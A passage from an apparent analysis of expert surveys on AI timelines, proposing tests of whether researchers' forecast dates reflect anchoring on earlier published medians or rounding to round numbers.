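An experiment could distinguish anchoring from reliance on published forecasts. Before asking for a date, researchers would randomly assign respondents to see an earlier survey's median, a number labelled as random, or no number.

| What respondents see | If anchoring matters | If people rely on forecasts as evidence | If neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier median | Dates move toward it | Dates move toward it | No change |
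| A random number | Dates move toward it | No change | No change |

The researchers could test for anchoring without inventing a survey result by showing one group the 2047 date for HLMI and another the 2116 date for full automation of labor, each correctly labeled. About 860 people gave years for HLMI in 2023. If answers were as spread out as they were then, two groups of 430 would usually be enough to detect a change in the median from 20 years to 25. The wheel experiment suggests a much larger effect, since a weight of 0.36 on dates 69 years apart would separate the groups by about 25 years.

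ESPAI randomly varied the target and the form of the question, but not whether people saw an earlier date. The nearest experiment that Grace and colleagues discuss is one by Ezra Karger and colleagues on existential risk from AI. College graduates who saw example odds of unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who saw the other version of the question. But the examples may also have taught people how to express tiny probabilities, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible to such effects.

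The second test needs no new survey because the ESPAI team has published its anonymised data. Analysts could count how many people answered exactly 10, 20 or 50 years and compare those counts with the counts for nearby answers. Adamczewski released code for analysing the 2023 answers but used it to study ways of combining them, not whether they cluster at round numbers.

His summary figures suggest a lot of rounding. For HLMI and full automation of labor, he gives the 15th-percentile, median and 85th-percentile answers to each of the three fixed-probabilities questions. Sixteen of those 18 answers are multiples of five, whereas only one in five whole numbers is. The two exceptions are two years and seven years, which correspond to 2025 and 2030, so some respondents may have thought of a round calendar year and worked out how far away it was.

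Clusters of answers at round numbers could come from rounding rather than anchoring, so a test would have to track them from one survey to the next. If people were anchored on 40 years, that answer should have stayed popular even as other opinions changed, whereas with rounding alone the most popular answers should have moved with opinion. The raw median fell from 40 years in 2016 to 20 in 2023, which fits rounding better, but only the individual answers can show whether a large group stayed at 40.
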